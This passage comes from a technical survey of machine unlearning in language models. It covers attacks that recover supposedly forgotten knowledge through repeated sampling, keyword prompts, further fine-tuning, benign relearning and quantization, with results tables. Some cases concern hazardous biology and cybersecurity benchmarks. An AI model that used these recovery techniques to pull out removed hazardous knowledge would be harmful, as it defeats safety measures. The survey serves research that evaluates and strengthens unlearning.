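Qian and colleagues then tried to recover answers to the questions that each model had apparently forgotten. One attack repeats key words of the question, on the theory that unlearning has only reduced the model's attention to them. The other samples five answers from the model's output distribution and succeeds if at least one is correct. The table shows the percentage of forgotten questions that each attack recovered. "Indirect" covers all six forms.

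| Model and method | Sampling, direct | Sampling, indirect | Keywords, direct | Keywords, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GA | 42.4 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 49.2 | 59.1 | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 73.5 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, GA | 18.0 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 29.8 | 31.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, GA | 82.6 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
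| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 39.0 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |

The very high rates for GA on Qwen3-32B apply to few questions, because GA had lowered that model's accuracy on direct questions by only 17.6 percent. PALU on Llama had the lowest rates, below 6 percent, but the model had also lost half its reasoning score.

Qian and colleagues conclude that answers to indirect questions are often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. Under sampling, this was true in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method. Guessing could again be responsible. If a model has a 30 percent chance of guessing the right continent on each draw, it has an 83 percent chance of being right at least once in five draws. With a 5 percent chance of guessing the right country, the figure is only 23 percent. The language model that graded the answers was also instructed to accept any response containing the correct answer,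 so a reply that listed several continents could count as a recovery. The keyword attack uses only the single most probable answer, so it gives guesses no extra chances. With that attack, answers to indirect questions were easier to recover in 12 of the 18 combinations, usually by a small margin.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, studied repeated sampling in more detail, and their TOFU tests include a retrained model. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k random draws. For a test that marks each answer as leaking or not, they draw n answers, count the c that leak, and estimate leak@k as

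1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak. They drew 200 answers to each question. If 2 of the 200 leak, the estimate is 1 percent for a single draw and 87 percent for 128 draws.

The next table shows leak@k for Llama-3.2-1B on the 10 percent TOFU task. An answer counts as a leak if another language model judges that the reference answer follows from it. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retention as two linked optimisation problems.

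| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

With 128 draws, NPO scored 0.745, but the retrained model, which never saw the forgotten authors, still scored 0.622. Most of the apparent leakage at 128 draws is therefore guessing. Guessing does not explain NPO's excess over the retrained model, which was 0.037 with one draw (31 percent of the excess before unlearning) and 0.123 with 128 draws (47 percent). Repeated sampling did find knowledge that a single draw understated, but far less than the raw scores suggest.

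An example from MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, shows how easily a correct guess can be mistaken for memory. One question is which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. The retrained model also produced 669 within 64 draws, presumably because it is a natural guess for a number close to 666.

Sampling can also recover an answer whose opening the model has learned to avoid. Reisizadeh and colleagues traced the probabilities in one response and found that once sampling picked the first token of the sensitive phrase, the model gave the rest high probability. We would expect this if unlearning had mostly made the opening words improbable, which is enough to satisfy the NPO loss.

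How much the model leaks depends on the sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities, and top-p restricts each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, when p was 0.2, leakage stayed nearly constant as the number of draws increased, even at a high temperature. When p was 1.0, leakage rose with the number of draws, even at a low temperature. A company that serves a model over the internet can keep p low, but it cannot control the settings of someone who has downloaded the weights.

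RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, samples the model's own answers during unlearning and adds any that leak the targeted knowledge to the forget set. This targets the paraphrases that training on a fixed answer fails to suppress or makes more likely. It reduced leakage at 128 draws to 0.041 without lowering the score on retained questions. However, RULE can choose its training examples with the same kind of automatic judgement that the test uses for grading, which may make the result look better than it is. It also made the model far less likely to answer correctly than a model that had never seen the data, which suits knowledge removal but is a poor match for data removal.

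A collapsed model also scores well on this measure. On open-ended WMDP biology questions, the model unlearned with NPO showed zero leakage at every number of draws because it produced gibberish. The model unlearned with RMU still produced text that could be graded, and it leaked more as the number of draws increased.

### Deducing the target from retained facts

Sampling looks for an answer that the model still gives directly. A user may not need that answer if the model still knows other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an invented family as an example. A developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so a user can ask for both facts and work out the third. (In a real family Wyatt might be a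 stepchild, and the conclusion would only be probable.)

Wu and colleagues say a method deeply unlearns a fact if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts using a given set of rules. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal achieves this, with none removed unnecessarily. A fact can have several such sets. In the example, removing the target fact and either the fact about the marriage or the fact about Wyatt's father is enough.

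Each method gets two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on the minimal set where that share is highest. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knows. Suppose the model knows these three facts and seven unrelated ones.

| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Target and Wyatt's father | 1 | 1 |
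| Target, Wyatt's father and the marriage | 1 | 0.875 |

To test real models, researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules, such as one linking husbands, fathers and children. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on these facts, then made the models unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time.

Gradient ascent (GA) could remove the target fact with little loss of accuracy. Preventing the model from deducing that fact was much harder and could require removing more than ten facts. On average, no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy for any model. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, for GA on Llama-2-7B, which lost about 160 of the 700 facts in trying to unlearn one.

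The threshold of 0.8 is also lenient. By definition, every fact in a minimal set must be removed, so the target can still be deduced if recall is below 1. A method could therefore pass the threshold while a user can still work out who Camila Flores's child is.

Deep unlearning may not have to do this much damage. Wu and colleagues trained each method on the target fact alone, without a retain set, and did not specify which supporting facts to remove. The supporting facts disappeared only as a side effect, along with many others. With GA on the two Llama models, about 60 percent of the family facts survived, compared with over 80 percent of the biographical ones. The damage spread to facts similar to the target, whether or not they could be used to deduce it. A developer who first worked out a minimal set of facts to remove and unlearned only those might lose far fewer.

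A developer who only wants data removal does not need deep unlearning, because a model retrained without the sentence about Camila Flores's child would still contain the other two facts. Anyone who wants deep unlearning has to choose which of the supporting facts to remove as well, and Xavier Ross might object if the fact that he is married were removed.

### Text related to the forget set

Most knowledge cannot be written as a short list of facts and rules. A model also learns a novel's style and fictional world, so a developer who removes the novel for copyright reasons may expect the model to get worse at fan fiction about it too. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgetting spreads to related text in this way in *The Erasure Illusion*.

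The researchers needed text that a model could have learned to produce from the forget set but that did not closely resemble it. They briefly fine-tuned a model on the forget set and sampled text that it had become more confident about. They then altered the samples to increase the distance between the numerical representations of their sentences and those of the forget set. They applied NPO and RMU to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and a set of texts on biological weapons as forget sets.

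In 61.1 percent of cases, a standard unlearning metric gave different results on the forget set and the related text. Jia and colleagues counted a difference if the two averages were more than half a standard deviation apart. The metrics usually showed less forgetting on the related text.

We should expect some difference, because the methods trained on the forget set rather than the related text. A difference of half a standard deviation is also weak evidence of what a user could obtain. A model may assign a relatively high probability to a sentence about a dragon without being able to recall anything from the novel. The experiment shows that a good score on the forget set doesn't reliably indicate whether the surrounding material has been removed. This matters most when the forget set is only a sample of what the developer wants to remove, and Jia and colleagues restrict their claim to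 that kind of unlearning.

### Widening the forget set

If forgetting does not spread far enough by itself, a developer can add related training examples to the forget set. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants a model to forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Removing the sentence that states this may not be enough if another sentence puts Acme's largest investment this year at about $850 million.

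Their method, GraphSU, links training examples that mention the same people, relations or values, that have similar meanings, or that would push the model's final representations in similar directions. It then spreads a score outwards from the forget set by repeating

r ← (1 − ρ)Pᵀr + ρs

Here r holds one score per training example, P determines how each example divides its score among its neighbours, and s puts all its weight on the forget set. In each round, the examples pass on part of their score and the forget set receives a new share, set by ρ. Examples with many strong, short links to the forget set end up with high scores. The method also unlearns the highest-scoring examples, at reduced strength.

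Khan and colleagues used templates to ask the model for the target after unlearning: directly, by paraphrase, through a related fact, through an alias and in several other ways. Leakage is the percentage of prompts that produce a response very close in meaning to the target. The table shows results for removing whole TOFU answers from GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. GRU adjusts the unlearning gradient to reduce harm to performance on retained data. Perplexity is measured on retained data, so lower is better.

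| Method | Leakage (%) | Retain perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.25 | 4.30 |
| DPO | 99.88 | 1.24 |
| NPO with a retain term | 91.50 | 4.79 |
| GA | 97.13 | 24.91 |
| GRU | 38.13 | 79.11 |
| GraphSU's loss, forget set only | 93.25 | 2.61 |
| GraphSU | 46.83 | 3.27 |

These results show both failures of global unlearning. DPO left the model fluent, but the target was as easy to obtain as before. GRU reduced leakage the most, but its perplexity of 79.11 suggests that it did so largely by damaging the model. GA damaged the model and still left the target exposed.

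GraphSU halved the leakage and kept perplexity low, but it damaged the model's answers to retained questions. Their word overlap with the reference answers was 42.4 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the model before unlearning. Khan and colleagues report the second figure from a separate experiment, which may not have used exactly the same questions.

The runs in the last two rows used the same loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of the added examples. However, more examples also mean more forgetting pressure. A run with the same number of randomly chosen examples would show how much the choice of neighbours contributed.

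On Llama-3.2-3B, GraphSU reduced whole-answer leakage to 13.3 percent, while every other method left at least 90 percent. When the task was to remove one detail from an answer and keep the rest, GraphSU left 87.0 percent and the best rival left 88.7 percent. These figures come from one training run per method.

The templates may account for much of GraphSU's advantage. In a further test on GPT-2 Medium, Khan and colleagues had another language model write new questions about the same targets without seeing the templates. On these questions, leakage by the original measure was 93.5 percent for GraphSU and 96.2 percent for training on the forget set alone. GraphSU's lead on that measure fell from 46 points with the templates to less than 3 with the new questions, though other ways of detecting a leak still gave it a lead of 12 to 14 points.

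## Tests by further training and compression

Anyone who has downloaded an unlearned model can change its weights by training it further or compressing it (storing each weight with fewer digits). Researchers use both methods to find out whether unlearning removed the target knowledge or only stopped it from appearing in answers. Suppose a model no longer says what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, but answers "historical fiction" again after a short round of training on texts about volcanoes. Those texts can't have taught it the genre, so the information must still have been in the weights.

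This reasoning works only if the new training neither contains nor implies the answer, and if the answer is hard to guess. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal for such questions. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct year) or 1949. If a model has fully unlearned the date, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from those it would have had if the年 year had been 1949. Formally, a method U removes the answer Y from the trained weights θ if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero, meaning that the unlearned weights give no clue to the answer. Deeb and Roger estimate how much information remains by trying to recover the answer.

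### Training on other forgotten facts

One test uses facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Researchers make a model unlearn all of them, then train it on four fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, a model that had lost the held-out dates should do no better than chance. If unlearning only suppressed the facts, training on some of them may make the rest recoverable. Using independent facts also removes the difference between data removal and knowledge removal, because even a retrained model could not infer the missing dates from what it kept.

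Deeb and Roger applied GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, at strengths that lowered accuracy on retained material by at most 5 percent. Besides the dates, they used MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP from which they had filtered overlapping questions. The unlearning data were plain text, while the later training and the test used multiple-choice questions. They report a recovery rate:

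accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after the new training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Giving the original model the same training was a good precaution, since practice with multiple-choice questions could improve any model's score. But the recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 70 percent and the unlearned one 61.6 percent, the recovery rate would be 88 percent, or 81 percent after subtracting from each score the 25 points expected from guessing among four options. Without that subtraction, a model answering at random would have a recovery rate of 36 percent. Deeb and Roger also picked the learning rate that gave the highest accuracy on the held-out facts, which favours recovery slightly. Even allowing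 for both problems, most of the knowledge was still there.

They ran the same test on invented birthdays, which the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. The results suggest that unlearning is harder to reverse for facts learned this way, so benchmarks like TOFU, which rely on such facts, may make unlearning methods look more robust than they are.

Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even when the new data doesn't come from the forget set, an effect that Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They found that training an unlearned model on general encyclopedia text about the Harry Potter series made it reproduce memorised passages word for word. Training on public medical articles likewise brought back hazardous biological knowledge. The Harry Potter result is stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived, because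 a model can't deduce a novel's exact wording from a description of it, whereas medical articles might supply some of the missing biology.

### Sentence structure and topic

Both of Hu and colleagues' examples used text on a subject related to the target. A later benchmark, BLUR, sorted training texts by how close their topic was to the target and reported that closer topics restored more of the unlearned knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. BLUR had trained for one pass over each set of texts, so models trained on larger sets received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score at any step, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as passages about Harry.

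Yoon and colleagues argue that it matters more whether the new text has the same sentence structure as the forgotten text. To test this, they made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten TOFU authors. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then trained the model on one of two sets of questions. The first asked other things about the ten forgotten authors, such as their genres and awards. The second asked for full names, like the target questions, but of authors the model was meant to remember.

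To measure structural similarity, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from one. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. The table shows the percentage of forgotten names that the model gave in full.

| Steps of new training | Unlearned model, other facts about the same authors | Unlearned model, names of other authors | Retrained model, either set |
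|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The last column is the control. Neither set taught the retrained model any of the names, although the first set contains them in sentences such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait." After training on that set, the retrained model still could not name the author from his birthplace, so such sentences do not give the answer away by themselves. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that there were only ten target questions, so the difference between 70 and 80 percent means little.

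Yoon and colleagues explain the result by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). Unlearning lowered the probability of the template more than that of the keyword, which can happen with any loss computed on the whole answer, such as NPO's. When they supplied the answer's opening words, the unlearned model completed about 90 percent of the names. Training on similarly worded answers makes the template likely again, and the model then produces the name.

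Most of these runs trained only small LoRA modules, but Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern after unlearning that could change every weight. In those models, further training with LoRA brought the names back faster than training all the weights did. Yoon and colleagues also tested models that had learned to refuse the target questions. These models stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with GA or NPO, but recovered nearly all of them within a few steps of new training.

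Another experiment tested knowledge from pretraining by asking Llama-2-7B ten trivia questions about Harry Potter after unlearning by GA. A second language model graded the answers. Further training on passages about Harry had little effect on the scores, even though the passages wholly or partly answered five of the questions. Training on similarly worded trivia about other fictional worlds, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, raised the scores to the original model's level and sometimes above it. Recovered knowledge alone cannot explain scores above the original model's, so practice at answering trivia probably improved the answers in general. A fair comparison would give the original model the same practice.

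As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues rewrite the forget questions in many sentence structures before unlearning. After 50 steps of GA on the rewritten questions, new training brought back none of the names. Forgetting also took fewer steps, which reduced the damage. The average score on retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewriting, though both are low. The new training used name questions in TOFU's usual wording, and questions as varied as the rewritten ones would be a harder test.

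### Dominant and minor components

Filler text shares neither topic nor wording with the target, so its effect needs another explanation. Xiao, Xu and colleagues look for one in the model's activations in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). They ran forget-set text through Llama-3.1-8B and computed the principal components of its activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and the many minor components each accounted for little.

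Let h_o be the activations before unlearning, h_u those after unlearning, and h_r those after further training. For a component with direction v_k, the share of the unlearning change that further training reverses is

⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

A value of 1 means a complete return to the original, and 0 means that the change remained. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

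Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for this from a linear approximation of training. After T steps, training has reversed a share of about 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change in a component, where σ² is the variance along that component and c is a constant. By the time training has reversed 90 percent of the change in a dominant component, it has reversed only 2.3 percent in a component with one hundredth of the variance. The derivation assumes that the new training text shares its dominant components with the forget set. Dominant components reflect patterns common to many texts, which could explain why loosely related text works.

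Their method, MCU, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning has to act on the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the model's feedforward layers away from their original directions. Some runs also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from each gradient. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions in a test like the one Deeb and Roger designed.

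| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Adding MCU to RMU lowered the final accuracy by only 0.7 points. CIR lowered it much more, and adding MCU to CIR lowered it by another 5.6 points. CIR also works by avoiding dominant components, so its success supports the explanation, but changing the loss alone achieved little.

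Xiao and colleagues emphasise that MCU reduced the rise in accuracy during further training from 17.0 points to 5.7 in the CIR runs. Part of that reduction arises because the model without MCU started at 20.2 percent, below chance, and a model can return to chance without recovering any knowledge. Final accuracy is a better comparison. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead of the dominant ones, final accuracy was 36.9 and 37.6 percent, about the same as without MCU, which is good evidence that the dominant components are the ones to avoid.

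### Distance moved and weights chosen

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that how hard unlearning is to reverse depends on which weights the update changes. Earlier research suggested that unlearning is harder to reverse if it moves the weights further from their original values. But random noise can also move them a long way, and it ruins the model without removing any particular knowledge.

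Their argument starts from how a single layer learns. Each output is a sum of inputs x_j multiplied by weights W_ij, so the gradient for W_ij contains the factor x_j. If an input is close to zero on the new training text, the weights attached to it barely change, and an unlearning update made to them survives. The update is therefore safest in weights whose inputs are active on forget-set text and close to zero on everything else.

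They call a weight forget-critical if it is large and its input is more active on the forget set than on retained text:

F_ij = |W_ij| × (input activity on the forget set ÷ input activity on the retain set)

The retain-critical score R_ij uses the inverse ratio. If D holds the squared change in every weight, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

It is high when the largest changes fall on forget-critical weights and avoid retain-critical ones. (Some of the published scores exceed 1, which a difference between these cosines cannot do, so the paper must have rescaled them.)

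Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared how well FRAG and distance predicted recovery in 30 TOFU models that had not collapsed. They trained each model on a mixture of forgotten and retained data and measured how much of the target returned. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Six of the 30 models were made with the researchers' own unlearning method, which follows the same principle as FRAG. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

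FRAG is less useful for choosing between global methods. On Llama-3.2-1B, GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all had average scores between 0.000 and 0.004, and RMU scored highest of the four and recovered the most. The two methods that scored much higher both prune the model, setting selected weights to zero. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates selective updates from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones.

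Their own method prunes forget-critical weights, which also reduces general ability. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3 to 42.9 percent. Training on retained data afterwards did not bring the knowledge back, and accuracy ended at 41.7 percent, still well above chance. With RMU, the same training raised accuracy from 47.9 to 55.2 percent. But pruning also cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8 to 66.8 percent, while RMU left it at 78.2. Protecting retain-critical weights more strongly kept more utility on TOFU but allowed more recovery.

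### Rounding the weights

Companies and hobbyists often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory. This uses no training text, so it cannot teach the model anything about the target. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* nevertheless reports that quantization can bring forgotten knowledge back.

The explanation lies in how little unlearning moves each weight. In the TOFU runs by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, GA moved Llama-3.2-1B a total distance of 0.875. Spread over roughly 1.2 billion weights, that is a typical change of about 0.000025 per weight. Suppose the rounded values are 0.01 apart:

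| | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | 0.031200 | 0.031175 |
| Rounded weight | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The weight would round to 0.02 only if it fell below 0.025, so rounding erases this change completely. If nearly all weights behave like this one, the quantized unlearned model is almost the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) gives this explanation and reports that knowledge retention returned to about 89 percent after quantization.

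Some changes survive rounding. A weight that moves from 0.025010 to 0.024985 crosses the rounding boundary and ends up 0.01 lower. With changes of 0.000025 and steps of 0.01, about one weight in 400 would cross a boundary, and its change would become 400 times larger. The average change would stay the same, but it would be concentrated in a few weights and much noisier. Whether forgetting survives therefore depends on the model and the method, and researchers have to measure it.

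In August 2026, Qian and colleagues published such measurements alongside their tests with sampling and repeated keywords. The table shows the percentage of direct questions that each model had apparently forgotten but answered correctly after quantization. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

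| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 85.7 | 79.7 | 77.7 |
| NPO | 82.3 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| Task vector | 39.0 | 66.4 | 56.8 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 27.6 | 17.9 |
| Attention shifting | 55.9 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| PALU | 4.0 | 51.2 | 0.0 |

GA and NPO lost most of their effect on all three models. RMU kept more of its effect on the Qwen models, perhaps because it usually trains only some layers. If the total change to the weights is similar, each weight in those layers has to change more, and a larger change is more likely to survive rounding.

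A low recovery rate after quantization does not mean that the knowledge is gone. With attention shifting on Qwen3-32B, quantization recovered none of the forgotten answers, but drawing five answers per question recovered 90.8 percent of them. A rate of exactly zero could also mean that the quantized model no longer gave usable answers. The rate can also overstate what the model still knows, because it counts only questions that the model had been getting wrong, and any disturbance will turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. Quantizing a model that never learned the facts would show how many answers change this way, though luck is unlikely to explain rates around 80 percent.

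### Repaired ability and recovered knowledge

Further training can also raise a score by repairing damage from unlearning, without bringing back any target knowledge. A forum study shows how hard it is to distinguish this repair from recovered knowledge. Its author trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All six had unlearned hazardous biology, on which the original model scored 73.2 percent. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them.

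| Method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK+AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

WMDP accuracy rose for all six models, but the author counts only five as showing possible recovery. The exception is GradDiff, whose MMLU score rose by about 30 points from chance, so the mathematics training may only have restored the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. That cannot explain the result for RMU, whose WMDP score rose by 41 points while its score on MMLU, a test in the same format, fell by three. The training could not have taught RMU the answers either, because school mathematics contains no biology.

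The author also checked whether the models' written explanations supported their multiple-choice answers. After a different intervention in the same study, which removed one direction from the activations, explanations supported only 40 percent of the answers that had changed to correct for RMU and 47 percent for a variant of it. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, though the grader knew how each answer had been produced. But even when the models had been correct all along, explanations supported only 60 to 63 percent of the answers. Much of the incoherence therefore came from unlearning and is weak evidence of whether the knowledge had returned.

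The NPO model wrote incoherent text in response to every question, so its score of 49.3 percent does not show that it has usable knowledge. The score is still well above chance, so something in the weights must favour the correct letters. That could be the hazardous knowledge, or ordinary biology knowledge that helps rule out wrong options.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by giving the same training to a model retrained without the target data. Both models then benefit from anything the new text teaches, from guesses based on ordinary biology and from practice in the test format. The retrained model has no damage to repair, so experimenters should compare final scores rather than gains. If a retrained model scored 54 percent on WMDP after the mathematics training, GradDiff's 54.1 percent would be no evidence of surviving knowledge. If it scored 35 percent, surviving knowledge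 would be the obvious explanation for the gap of about 19 points.

Nobody has a retrained model for Llama's knowledge of biology, and the nearest substitutes are models pretrained on filtered text. TOFU does provide a retrained model, which Chen, Hsieh and colleagues included in their tests. The next table shows averages over the three forget-set sizes for Llama-3.2-1B. Extraction strength is higher when the model can complete a target answer given less of its beginning.

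| Model | Utility before further training | Extraction strength before | After training on retained data | After training on forgotten and retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| GA | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

GA had collapsed its model's general ability. Further training on retained data alone brought utility back to 0.598, the level of the retrained model, but also raised extraction strength to 0.284, more than four times the retrained model's. Part of the forgotten biographies was still in the weights and became recoverable again as the model regained its fluency.

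The new training included the forgotten biographies themselves, so some of the recovery in the last column could be relearning from scratch. The retrained model serves as the control, and the same training raised it only from 0.064 to 0.071. Relearning therefore accounts for very little of RMU's rise to 0.742, and most of it must come from what unlearning had left in the weights.

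## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can test what an unlearned model still contains by training it further or compressing it. They can also examine the model without changing it, by measuring its activations or the probabilities it assigns to answers it does not choose. These measurements might distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that still computes the answer but outputs something else.

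In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before unlearning, after it, and after a short round of further training. They made Yi-6B unlearn computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, using six methods: GA, NPO, training on random labels, and versions of GA and NPO with retain terms. They made Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems, using GA, NPO or training on random labels.

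### Four measures of internal change

A layer turns each text into a vector with thousands of entries. The first principal component is the direction along which these vectors vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between this direction in the original model and in the changed one, so it is 1 if the direction is the same and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. PCA shift measures how far the average vector has moved along this direction.

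Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the directions at once. It starts from a table K that records how similar the layer's vectors are for every pair of texts, and a second table K′ for the changed model. After centring both tables,

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

The result is between 0 and 1. It stays at 1 if all the layer's vectors rotate together, because the rotation doesn't change how similar the vectors for different texts are.

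The Fisher information of a weight is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight, over a set of texts. A high value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the model's predictions. When the values fall towards zero across a layer, small changes to most of its weights no longer have much effect on the predictions.

One weakness of PCA similarity is that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a cosine of −1 describes the same axis as a cosine of 1. Xu and colleagues interpret values near −1 as a large change, so some of their lowest scores may exaggerate the damage.

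### Four regimes

Xu and colleagues sort unlearning runs by whether performance returns after brief further training and whether the model's general ability collapsed.

| | Performance returns | Performance does not return |
|---|---|---|
| General ability mostly intact | Reversible forgetting | Irreversible forgetting |
| General ability collapses | Reversible catastrophic forgetting | Irreversible catastrophic forgetting |

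Developers want irreversible forgetting, a permanent loss confined to the forget set. None of the published Yi-6B results clearly shows this. The next table gives Yi-6B's prediction accuracy, in percent, after unlearning with GA or random labels. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained briefly | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained briefly |
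|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 60.3 | 76.9 | 50.9 | 65.5 |
| GA | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| GA | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| GA | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
| GA | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Random labels | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.4 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 65.3 |
| Random labels | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

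After one unlearning request, further training restored the ability the model had lost. A hundred requests at a low learning rate destroyed most of the model's ability, but further training restored that too. After a hundred requests at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, almost none of the lost ability was recoverable.

A few large updates may do more lasting harm than many small ones. Six requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵ damaged the model less than a hundred at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but it then recovered to only 58.7 percent on the retain set, compared with 65.0 percent after the hundred. The weaker recovery could instead be because six requests leave less forgotten text to train on.

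The threshold was lower for Qwen, whose original accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 80.1 percent. Every GA run reduced that accuracy to zero. Further training restored it to 77.8 percent after six requests at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but it stayed at zero after a hundred requests at the same rate. With NPO, accuracy was 71.8 percent after six requests but 0.4 percent after a hundred, and further training did not restore it. Yi-6B had stayed below its threshold after a hundred requests at this learning rate, but it unlearned different material, so the results do not show whether the model or the material made the difference.

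### Collapse with the features intact

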